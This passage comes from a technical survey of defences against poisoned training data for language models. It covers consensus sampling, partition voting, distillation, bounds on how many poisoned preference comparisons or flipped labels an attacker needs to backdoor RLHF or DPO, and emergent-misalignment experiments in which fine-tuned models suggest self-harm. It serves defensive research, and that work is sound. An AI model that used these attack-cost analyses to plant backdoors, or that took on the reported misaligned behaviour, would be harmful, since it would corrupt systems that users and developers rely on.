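This is 0.6 at λ = 1 and never falls below 0.2, the poisoned share. The penalty works better if a reference trained only on a poisoned source doesn't show the backdoor, as in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, because that reference also gives the normal answer.

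When the trained model is the first argument of the penalty, the result depends on how extreme the poisoned references are. If both give the bad answer 90% of the time, the fitted probability at λ = 1 is 0.12, compared with 0.09 for a single clean reference. If both give the normal answer only one time in 10²⁴, the average log-odds are zero and the fitted probability is 0.78. Long answers often have probabilities below 10⁻²⁴ because they are products over hundreds of tokens, although a value that small would be implausible for a single word.

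### Theory for preference training with several references

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves the same two results for training on rewards. The single-reference formulas still give the best model if the reference is G when the trained model comes first in the KL penalty, and A when the references come first. Earlier work only approximated the first case, using the harmonic mean of the references. One reference can veto an output even more easily under the harmonic mean than under G, because the smallest probability dominates the harmonic mean.

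The paper also bounds how quickly training approaches the best model as the number n of preference comparisons grows. When the trained model comes first in the penalty, the shortfall in the penalised objective shrinks like 1/n, and the shortfall in reward alone shrinks like 1/√n. When the references come first, both shrink like 1/√n.

The 1/n bound has large constants. For rewards between 0 and 1, β = 1, 1,000 candidate reward functions and 95% confidence, it takes about 69,000 comparisons for the bound to fall below 1, which is the whole range of the reward. This is the best case, in which the trained model never makes an output more likely than the combined reference does.

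These theorems deal with limited data and give no guarantee against a poisoned reference. The paper uses several references for diversity and to take advantage of the many models available, and it assumes the preference data is honest. Its bounds grow with a coverage constant, the largest factor by which a trained model's probability for an answer can exceed the combined reference's. If one of three references gives a good answer a probability of one in a trillion, that can multiply the constant by 10,000.

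### Consensus sampling

The median in the example ignored the poisoned reference. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a general version of this. Let S be a set of safe models that form a majority, and let Δ be their overlap, the sum over all outputs of the lowest probability that any model in S gives. If the models in S are identical, Δ is 1, and if no output is possible under all of them, it is 0. For any set U of bad outputs, the normalised median then satisfies

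p_med(U) ≤ (1/Δ) Σ_{i in S} πᵢ(U).

The difficulty is that nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median. Consensus sampling is a practical substitute. The developer chooses s, the number of the N models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Pick one of the N models at random and generate an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under every model.
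3. Divide the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all N, and return y with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

In the three-model example with s = 2, the bad output has a mean probability of 0.3, but its two smallest probabilities average 0.000001, so the procedure accepts it about three times in a million when it comes up. The normal answer has a probability of almost 1 under two models and 0.1 under the third, so the procedure accepts it 79% of the time. Each round returns the normal answer with probability 0.55, and the chance of abstaining after five rounds is 2%.

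The risk bound follows from step 3. In one round, the chance of drawing y is the mean of all N probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance ratio leaves the mean of the s smallest, which can't exceed the mean probability of y under the s safe models, whichever those are. Adding up over the bad outputs and the R rounds gives

probability of a bad output ≤ R × (average over the s safest models).

This holds for every prompt and every definition of a bad output, and the developer doesn't have to know either the definition or which models are safe. Kalai and colleagues also show that the poisoned models' influence is equivalent to having the safe models write R candidate answers and letting the attacker either pick one or make the procedure abstain.

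With ten per-source models and s = 8, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least three. The method is less useful against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

### Abstention and overlap

A procedure that never answers is always safe, so the abstention rate matters as much as the risk. Let Z be the chance that one round returns an answer. The procedure abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, and Z is at least Δ/s if more than half of the models are safe. With two safe models out of three and an overlap Δ of 0.2, it abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. Getting this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the models improves both the worst-case risk and the abstention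 rate.

The overlap shrinks quickly in long answers, even when models differ only in style. If one model uses the first of two equally good phrasings 60% of the time and another uses it 40% of the time, their overlap on one such choice is 0.8, but after 100 independent choices it is about 0.04. Real models' choices are less independent, since a text that begins with one convention usually continues with it. Still, Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between language models trained in the same way. They expect more overlap on short, tightly specified answers, and suggest training models to stay close to a common distribution, such as that of a small trusted model. Per-source references fine-tuned from the same starting model might also overlap more than unrelated models, but Kalai and colleagues did not test this.

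In their main experiment, an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, made pictures from 30 short prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the generator. The third used the same generator but hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each picture by controlling the random choices, which left no visible sign. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 altered pictures. Picking a source at random would return an altered picture a third of the time.

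| Maximum rounds R | Abstentions | Altered pictures returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, the true rate of altered pictures could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy. The two safe sources had identical distributions, so they overlapped perfectly. The altered source gave probability one to its own picture and zero to every other, which made its pictures stand out as much as possible. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check.

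Consensus sampling combines separate models each time someone enters a prompt. It doesn't produce a single trained model, so the developer has to store all N models and run them for every candidate answer.

### The precursor in copyright protection

The method grew out of work on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) presents CP-Δ, an algorithm designed to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. CP-Δ splits the data into two parts and trains a model on each, so if a work appears in only one part, the other model was not trained on it. The algorithm then combines the two models by taking either the lower of their two probabilities for each output or the geometric mean, and normalising.

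The lower-probability version limits how much more likely any output can be than it would be under a model that never saw the work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) formally defines this property, called near access-freeness, as requiring the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities to stay below a fixed limit for every output. The geometric mean limits only the KL divergence, which is an average over outputs.

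CP-Δ is hard to run on language models because normalising requires a sum over all possible texts. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) describes CP-k, a more flexible alternative from the same work. CP-k takes any existing model and rejects outputs that are much more likely under it than under at least one of the safe models. A developer could apply CP-k to a model trained on pooled data, checking its outputs against the per-source references. But in its original form, the method needs every reference to be safe, and a poisoned one could cause it to reject good answers.

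A later method, CP-Fuse, adjusts how much weight it gives each of the two models as it generates text, so that the text so far stays about equally likely under both. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) reports that CP-Δ reproduced substantially more memorised text than CP-Fuse in its tests. In the copyright setting, however, there is no attacker arranging the works across the two parts of the data to defeat the method.

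### A revision that never abstains

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2026, first released December 2025), Cui, Fu and colleagues object that consensus sampling abstains too often, and that colluding models can make it abstain more by giving good answers very low probabilities. Their revision, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it selects up to s candidates with the highest acceptance ratios. It then adds up the N − s largest probabilities that the models give each candidate, and returns the one with the highest total.

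The risk bound gains a term:

R × (average over the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that this last step returns a bad output. Cui and colleagues argue that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows. That requires R to be large compared with 1/Z. When overlap is low, Z is close to zero, and the extra term is close to ρ, which the theorem doesn't limit.

A small example shows how large ρ can be. Suppose three models have no outputs in common, s = 2 and R = 2. The poisoned model always gives the same bad output, while the two honest ones spread their probability over many good answers. Consensus sampling always abstains. The revision keeps both candidates and ranks them by the highest probability any single model gives them, so the bad output comes first whenever it is among them. It is among them with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 56%, whereas picking a model at random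 gives the bad output with probability 33%.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of models. They built the safe models' distributions from the outputs of three Qwen models on harmful prompts, then altered these to create the unsafe models' distributions. The table shows where the final answers came from, averaged over all settings. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

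| Method and setting | Answer from a safe model | Abstained | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsafe minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Revised, unsafe minority | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Original, colluding models | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Revised, colluding models | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

Their measure of safety, in the left column, counts an abstention as a failure. The revision does far better on this measure, but it also roughly doubled how often an unsafe model supplied the answer. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a bad answer is worse than no answer, as it often is with backdoors.

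### Voting over separately trained models

When there are only a few possible answers, overlap is less of a problem and models can vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to one of many partitions, trains a classifier on each partition and takes the majority vote. Adding or removing an example affects only one partition, and changing an example's content affects at most two. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the top two classes by at most two, so if the gap is at least 2k + 1, k changed votes can't alter the result. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, it could certify at least half against nine inserted examples.

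Tolerating nine poisoned examples would be little use against a contributor who can poison 1,000. If the developer assigns examples to partitions at random, two malicious contributors will get their data into every partition. But if each partition contains only one contributor's data, those two can change only two of the ten models' votes, whatever they write. If the winner then leads by five or more votes, they can't have changed the outcome.

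*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The honest contributors' models never learned the trigger, so they outvote the others on triggered inputs too.

The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this is largely unavoidable. It conjectures that if even the most efficient learner needs n examples to get an input right, the number of poisoned examples a training set can tolerate is roughly its size divided by n. For a skill that takes 1,000 examples to learn, a pool of 10,000 could tolerate only about ten poisoned examples. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence against poisoned examples.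 The conjecture doesn't apply directly to whole poisoned sources, where the learner also knows who supplied each example.

The standard certificate is pessimistic because it assumes one poisoned example can change a partition's vote to anything. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces that assumption with an analysis of the models, for attackers who can change only labels.

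### Voting on generated text

Text is harder to certify because changing one token can change all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token before generating the next. Their method gives two kinds of certificate. One is the number of changed examples below which the output can't change. The other is the number needed to produce a particular harmful output, which is often larger because the attacker needs votes for one specific token.

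They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 partitions and fine-tuned a model with about 1 billion parameters on each. The models' vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test case, the certificate covered about 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data. It holds even if each changed example corrupts a whole partition, so if each partition came from a different contributor, it would also cover about 249 malicious contributors, almost half of the 500. But running all the models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

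The guarantees were weaker for longer answers. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on separate parts of a preference dataset, using three different starting models. Plain majority voting certified an average of about six tokens against any change when one training example was changed, and at most half a token when nine were changed. Adding a run-off vote raised these averages to about eight tokens and about one token. Against a specific harmful continuation, their basic method certified 20 to 25 tokens with one changed example and 8 or 9 tokens with nine changed examples.

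Voting did much better against an actual attack than these certificates suggest. When an attacker manipulated 10% of the preference dataset, the most successful attack on a single model worked 48.9% of the time, and voting reduced this to 5.7%. The certificates don't explain this result, because the poison was spread over the whole dataset. Voting may have worked partly because each model saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples. The share of poison was the same in every part, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share.

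### Distilling the combination into one model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of others, which would avoid the need to run many models. Training the student on the references' average predictions with cross-entropy loss minimises the sum of KL(reference‖model) over the training prompts. Penalised training does the same when λ is so large that the pooled data no longer matter. Experiments on distillation therefore test the arithmetic mean fairly directly.

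In *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019), several parties trained their own models and shared only their predictions on a public set of unlabelled data. A server filtered out unusual predictions, and the parties fine-tuned their models on the average of the rest. A prediction for ten classes has only ten numbers, so the robust average avoids the error that grows with the number of model parameters. Across four datasets, the strongest poisoning attacks tested lowered accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

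Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, trained a single server model this way and designed stronger attacks. Because predictions are probabilities, malicious parties can introduce only a limited error, even into a plain average. Roux et al. prove that if a share α of the parties is malicious, they can change the average gradient by at most √2·α·C, where C depends on the model and the data. If the server averages parameters instead, a single malicious party can move the average anywhere.

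The table gives the server model's accuracy on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when 9 of 20 parties were malicious. Without an attack, the accuracy was 80.2%.

| Attack | Mean | Geometric median | *Cronus* filter | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Least likely class | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Most dissimilar class | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

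ExpGuard, Roux and colleagues' own defence, reduces the weight of parties whose predictions have been unusual across many images and earlier rounds. It nearly eliminated the effect of these attacks. But when the attackers kept their predictions within the range of the honest ones, accuracy with ExpGuard fell to about 73%, slightly below that of the plain mean. The researchers gave every party data from the same distribution and measured overall accuracy, so the results are weak evidence about backdoors or contributors whose data differ.

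### Which guarantees the student keeps

Partition voting can pass on a strong guarantee to the student model. Suppose the developer supplies the prompts, has the ten per-source models vote on short answers, and keeps a prompt only if the top answer leads the runner-up by at least five votes. Two malicious contributors can't have changed any of the remaining answers. If every prompt passes, the student's training set is the same as it would have been had those two been honest. Training from the same starting model with the same random seed then produces the same student, so the guarantee covers every input, including those with triggers.

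If some prompts fail, the attackers may have influenced which ones. For example, if two malicious contributors switch sides, a nine-to-one vote becomes seven to three and the prompt drops out. Attackers can therefore remove true answers wherever even one honest model disagrees with the rest, although they can't insert false ones.

Consensus sampling gives a weaker guarantee for longer answers. The safe models could have written each answer in the student's training set, but the attacker may have chosen it from R candidates. Kalai and colleagues bound this influence at log₂(R + 1) bits per answer and warn that it accumulates. At R = 4, a training set of 10,000 answers could carry up to about 23,000 bits chosen by the attacker. At R = 1, the attacker can only remove answers.

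The bound on bad outputs doesn't transfer to the student unless the student matches the combined models very closely. Suppose the combination gives a bad output one time in a million. If KL(combination‖student) is 0.01 nats on that prompt, the student could give the bad output about 1% of the time. If KL(student‖combination) is 0.01 nats instead, the student could give it about 0.16% of the time. The student also isn't trained to abstain on prompts where the models disagreed, because those prompts are missing from its training set.

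No 2026 work appears to distil consensus sampling or certified votes into one model and prove a guarantee for the result. The method of Narang and colleagues comes closest in practice, since it trains a fresh model on answers that reflect agreement between per-source copies. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) produces students certified against small changes to the input, not against poisoned data. The students' certificates come from a special training loss, since their teachers are not certified.

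For training on rewards, the median offers another route to a single model. The penalty KL(model‖median) requires only the median probability of answers that the model itself has generated, so the developer doesn't have to sample from the median. The normalising constant doesn't matter either, because it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Combining the median's risk bound with the exponential bound for a single reference gives, at the exact optimum,

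π*(U) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β) · (1/Δ) Σ_{i in S} πᵢ(U).

In the three-reference example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the bad output's probability is at most 4.4%, however extreme the poisoned reference is. With the geometric mean, there is no such limit. But the bound depends on overlap, and for long answers Δ may be so small that the bound rules nothing out.

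## How much poisoned preference data it takes to move a penalised model: the proofs

The exponential bound limits the damage from a poisoned reward in reward-based training, but it doesn't give the number of human judgements an attacker would have to poison to reach a chosen result. Several proofs bound that number for simplified models.

### Two ways to learn from comparisons

Developers usually collect judgements as comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that

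P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 1 means that people prefer the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model that makes the recorded choices as likely as possible, then trains the language model on that model's rewards with the KL penalty described earlier. The reference π₀ and the penalty strength β are used only in the second stage.

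Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It relies on the earlier result that, at the exact optimum, r(y) equals β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant and gives a loss for each comparison, with winner y_w and loser y_l:

−ln σ(β ln[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)]).

Here β and the reference model are inside the loss. At a smaller β, the model has to move further from the reference to fit the same choices.

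Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, the reference model gives the bad one once in a million times, and a share p of the comparisons favour the bad one. With no other constraint, RLHF and DPO both add ln(p/(1 − p))/β to the log-odds of the bad answer. If p is 0.99, the fitted model gives the bad answer about once in 10,000 times at β = 1, but practically always at β = 0.1. If every comparison favours the bad answer, as with a trigger that appears only in poisoned data, its probability approaches 1 for any β. In RLHF, the developer can recover the exponential bound by clipping the rewards, but DPO has no separate reward to clip.

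### How many comparisons an attacker must add

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds comparisons to n clean ones so that training ends close to a target model. The attacker knows everything about the training and can write answers with any features it needs. The models are log-linear, meaning the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·ψ), where ψ is a fixed list of numbers describing the prompt and answer. Rewards are also linear in such features. This resembles training only the last layer of a network.

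Both methods also add a quadratic penalty of strength λ to their loss. In RLHF, the penalty on the reward model is (λ/2)‖ω‖², which pulls the reward parameters ω towards zero. In DPO, it is (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which pulls the model's parameters θ towards the reference parameters θ₀. The penalty keeps the fitted parameters finite even when the comparisons are unanimous.

With no clean data, the attacker needs enough poisoned comparisons to balance the gradient of RLHF's quadratic penalty at the target reward parameters ω†. The size of that gradient multiplied by the length of ω† is λ‖ω†‖². On the same scale, a poisoned comparison that the target reward model explains with a reward gap of x contributes x/(1 + e^x) in the opposite direction. This contribution is never more than 0.278, its value at x = 1.28, because a comparison that the model already explains well has very little gradient. The attacker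 therefore needs about λ‖ω†‖²/0.278 comparisons.

For RLHF with clean data, single answers and β above zero, Nika and colleagues prove that an attacker needs at most a constant times

β²(KL(π†‖π₀) − ε′)²/(s²G²) + n/s⁴

comparisons. Here π† is the target model, ε′ is the divergence the attacker tolerates, s measures how well the clean data cover every direction in feature space, and G is the average difference in features between the target and the model the attack produces. The bound grows with β, with the target's divergence from the reference, and with n. To hit the target exactly, the attacker needs at most

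(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖)/0.278

comparisons, rounded up. If the reward and the model use the same features, ω† is β(θ† − θ₀), so a tenfold larger β makes the required reward parameters ten times as long.

These are upper bounds, so they show how many comparisons are enough for an attacker, and a cheaper attack may exist. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Apart from rounding, the attacker needs at least

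(λ/0.278)(‖θ† − θ₀‖ − √ε′)² − n

comparisons, where ε′ is now the allowed squared distance from the target. The bound subtracts n because the clean comparisons might happen to support the target. It contains no β, since an attacker free to choose the features can compensate for any β. The matching upper bound does contain β, in a factor of nβ + λ, because honest comparisons pull harder when β is larger.

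This example uses λ = 1, β = 0.1, reference parameters of zero and a target at distance 10, and assumes that clean training barely moves the model. The bounds below ignore the tolerances.

| Clean comparisons | Enough against RLHF | Necessary against DPO | Enough against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 360 | 360 |
| 8,000 | about 57,000 | 0 | about 860,000 |

With 8,000 clean comparisons, the lower bound for DPO rules nothing out. It would become positive only if λ exceeded about 22.

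Nika and colleagues divide the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF, and conclude that DPO stays closer to the reference when the target is far away. The ratio is about 100 in the example with no clean data. With 100 clean comparisons it falls to 0.36, which is too low to show that DPO is harder to attack.

The factor of 100 comes from how the two methods measure λ. Replacing θ − θ₀ with ω/β in the DPO objective turns it into the reward model's objective with a quadratic penalty of λ/β², which is 100 times as strong at β = 0.1. A developer who used that strength in RLHF would get the same model. Standard DPO has no quadratic penalty, so the lower bound gives it no protection.

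The upper bounds grow in proportion to n because they cover targets that contradict the honest comparisons. To reach such a target, the poisoned comparisons have to outweigh all the honest ones. A backdoor tied to a feature that the honest comparisons never contain takes only as many poisoned comparisons as when n = 0, so the bounds are compatible with the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. The shared-centre example has a backdoor of this kind, and four poisoned comparisons are enough against RLHF even if the developer has a million clean ones.

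### How many labels an attacker must flip

An attacker with less control may only be able to reverse the labels on existing comparisons. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show that in log-linear DPO each reversal has a simple effect. Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let z be β(θ − θ₀)·v. The gradient of the loss on that comparison is β(σ(z) − 1)v. Reversing the label changes the signs of v and z, which makes the gradient βσ(z)v. The difference is

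βv,

whatever the current parameters are. To reach a target, the attacker has to find comparisons whose shifts add up to −g†, where g† is the gradient of the clean loss at the target.

Features have length at most 1, so no flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β. An exact attack therefore requires at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. This seems to make a smaller β safer, but g† depends on β too. Suppose all 10,000 comparisons test a single feature with differences of length 1, and 9,000 favour the good answer. The target is 10 units from the reference in the bad direction. Without a quadratic penalty, the attacker must flip

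10,000 × [0.9 − σ(−10β)]

labels. That is 4,250 at β = 0.01, 6,311 at β = 0.1 and 9,000 at β = 1. A hundredfold increase in β roughly doubles the cost. The theorem's lower bound is half of each number, because it allows for differences of length 2. A quadratic penalty adds 10λ/β flips, so this part of the cost rises as β falls.

The directions of the shifts also matter. Yang and colleagues prove that no K flips can reach the target if

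‖g†‖² > b²[K + cK(K − 1)],

where b is the largest single shift and c is the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. If g† is 20 times as long as b, an attacker whose shifts can all point the same way might succeed with 20 flips. With c = 0.01 it needs at least 157, and with perpendicular shifts at least 400. A malicious contributor who writes the answers too can choose pairs whose shifts line up, so a certificate computed from honest pairs doesn't cover that attack.

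### Removing the most influential comparisons

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) develops a defence based on the constant shift. The size of each possible shift, β‖v‖, is the same whether or not someone has flipped the label. The developer can therefore rank all n comparisons by this size before training, remove the K largest, and train on the rest. K must be at least the number of flipped labels.

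Write S for the sum of the K largest shifts and δ for the next largest. Yang and colleagues prove that, at any parameters in the training region, the gradient on the remaining data differs from the full clean gradient by at most

Δ = (Kδ + S)/n + Kδ/(n − K).

The first term covers the bias from removing comparisons, and is never more than 4βK/n. The second covers flips among the comparisons that remain.

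In an example with 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, the 20 longest feature differences have length 1.5 and the others 0.5, so the possible shifts are 0.15 and 0.05. With K = 20, the bias term is 0.0004 and the surviving flips add 0.0001, which makes 0.0005. Without any removal, 20 flips could shift the gradient by at most S/n, or 0.0003. The formula for Δ always exceeds S/n, so by itself it cannot show that removal helps. Removal helps when the removed comparisons resemble the rest, because the actual bias is then close to zero and only the 0.0001 from surviving flips remains.

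To turn this into a bound on the parameters, Yang and colleagues assume that training never goes further than a radius R from the reference. Within that region the loss has a curvature of at least

μ = β² · c_R · s,

where c_R is the smallest value of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) in the region and s is again the data's coverage of feature space. The attacked model then stays within Δ/μ of the model that clean data would have produced. In the example, let R be 10 and let the differences be spread evenly over five parameters, so that s is 0.05. Then z is at most 0.5, c_R is 0.235, μ is 0.00012 and the distance is at most 4.3.

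A distance of 4.3 is a weak guarantee. Yang and colleagues bound the KL divergence of the attacked model from the clean one by half the squared distance, here 9.1 nats. Within that bound, the attacked model could always give an answer that the clean model gives once in 8,600 times. More parameters weaken the guarantee further, because s falls at least in proportion to their number.

Since Δ is proportional to β and μ is proportional to β²c_R, the bound on distance scales as 1/(βc_R). In the example it is 40 at β = 0.01, 4.3 at β = 0.1, 2.2 at β = 0.3 and 15 at β = 1. The bound is large at small β because the honest comparisons hold the parameters in place only weakly. It rises again at large β because c_R shrinks roughly exponentially, since the region includes parameters where the loss is almost flat. This second rise depends on keeping R fixed, whereas a larger β would normally keep training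 closer to the reference.

A quadratic penalty towards the reference adds λ to the curvature but also pulls the model away from what the clean data teach. The bound becomes

(Δ + λR)/(μ + λ),

which always lies between Δ/μ and R. At λ = 0.001 it rises from 4.3 to 9.4. The penalty improves the bound only when Δ/μ exceeds R, and even then it can't bring it below R, which is what the developer could guarantee by keeping the reference and not training at all.

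That comparison is unfavourable to the penalty because it counts as error everything the penalty stops the model from learning from clean data. If we instead compare with a clean model trained with the same penalty, the λR term disappears and the bound falls from 4.3 to 0.45.

### When a share of the comparisons is arbitrary

Corruption-robust preference learning assumes a stronger attacker, who can inspect the data and completely rewrite a share ε of the comparisons, including the answers. The proofs bound how much less reward the trained model gets than a good one.

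Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, fit the reward model to the 1 − ε share of comparisons that it explains best. Their algorithm alternates between choosing those comparisons and refitting the rewards. In their settings with weaker coverage, it then picks a model that does well under the worst reward function still consistent with the data. The protection comes from these steps, since the method has no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

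If the data cover every direction in feature space, the lost reward is roughly proportional to ε, the fraction of comparisons corrupted. With weaker coverage it is of order ε^(1/4), or √ε under a different coverage condition and with a new algorithm. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the three losses are 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1. The first result requires a coverage constant of at least 5ε, and with single answers and d features that constant can't exceed 4/d. The result therefore applies only when ε is at most 0.8/d, which means at most four features if a fifth of the comparisons are corrupted.

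Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, consider corrupted labels only, and treat RLHF and DPO together. Under linear assumptions both reduce to logistic regression, where the unknown parameters are the rewards in RLHF and β(θ − θ₀) in DPO. For DPO, the part of the loss due to corruption is of order

B√κ · √ε/γ, with γ = 1/(2 + e^(βB) + e^(−βB)),

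where B limits the length of the parameters and κ measures how poorly the data cover the possible models. The factor 1/γ is 5 when βB is 1 and 150 when βB is 5. If the range of rewards is fixed, βB is fixed too and B grows as 1/β, so a tenfold weaker penalty makes the bound ten times worse. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce this term.

In this analysis, RLHF needs good coverage only of the model it is compared with, because it can account for its uncertainty and avoid answers the data cover poorly. DPO does not do this, so its bound depends on coverage of every model in the class. Zhou and colleagues also found that an error in an earlier proof by Mandal and colleagues had removed a factor of 1/γ. The 2026 version of that theorem includes a factor exponential in the length of the features.

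The earlier *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives each label its own adjustable offset, so that the reward model needn't fit a bad label, and penalises the absolute size of these offsets. This limits each comparison's influence on the rewards, much as Duan and Wang's penalty limits each source's. The paper proves that the squared reward error is of order (k + A)/n for k bad labels and A prompt–answer combinations. The error goes to zero if the share of bad labels does, but not if that share stays at 20%. However, at the penalty strength in the theorem, increasing an offset always adds more to the penalty than it takes off the training loss, so the best offsets are all zero and the theorem in effect describes ordinary training.

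*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends trimming to several agents, each with its own preferences. It measures failure by the Nash gap, the total agents could gain if each changed its behaviour while the others kept theirs. For k agents, the gap is roughly kε when the data cover every direction, and k√ε when they cover only an equilibrium and departures from it by a single agent. With five agents and ε = 0.01, these are 0.05 and 0.5, ignoring constants.

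Both of those algorithms would take too long to run. Nika and colleagues also achieve k√ε for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which agents follow a shared random signal and none gains by ignoring it from the start. Their algorithm for this case runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

### Limits when the attacker controls whole sources

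Apart from a few side results, all of these proofs rely on linear or log-linear models. In a full neural network, Yang and colleagues can still write down exactly how much a flipped label shifts the gradient, but the shift changes as the parameters change, so a ranking made before training may be wrong later. It is also unclear whether an attacker who adds comparisons can reach an arbitrary target in such a network.

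The bounds that involve a reference also assume that the reference is clean. In the DPO example with no clean data, the attacker needed 360 comparisons to reach a target at distance 10. If someone had already poisoned the reference so that the target was only at distance 1, the attacker would need only four, and would need none if the reference already equalled the target.

The bounds in these proofs depend on how many comparisons are corrupted, regardless of who supplied them. If two of ten contributors are malicious and each contributor supplies 1,000 comparisons, then K = 2,000 and ε = 0.2. In the trimming example, the bound on the distance between the attacked and clean models then rises from 4.3 to about 280, which is uninformative because no two models in the training region can be more than 20 apart. The malicious contributors can also write pairs whose possible shifts fall just below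 the cut-off, so that trimming removes honest comparisons instead. Knowing that all 2,000 corrupted comparisons came from the same two contributors would help a learner, as it did in the theorems of Konstantinov and colleagues, but none of these methods uses that information.

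## Experiments on fine-tuning language models with harmful data

The proofs about poisoned preferences mostly cover linear models. In a language model, harmful data can also change behaviour on subjects absent from the data. Several groups have measured this effect and tested whether a penalty prevents it. Most of their experiments use one harmful dataset and a reference model they have good reason to trust, which is the easiest case for a penalty to handle.

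### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. As Kaczér and colleagues recount, the models learned to do so, but they also began to suggest self-harm and express racist and sexist views when asked about unrelated subjects. This spread of bad behaviour beyond the subject of the training is called emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical, legal and financial advice. If one contributor to pooled training data supplies bad answers on one subject, testing the model only on that subject could therefore miss much of the damage.

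Fine-tuning on harmful data may cause misalignment partly by making a model forget its earlier safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data also causes some misalignment, though much less, which supports this explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, but the lowest-voted answers caused more.

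*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found that a model needs a smaller change in its parameters to become generally misaligned than to become misaligned on only one subject, and that the general solution is also more stable. If so, ordinary training would tend to find the general solution first.

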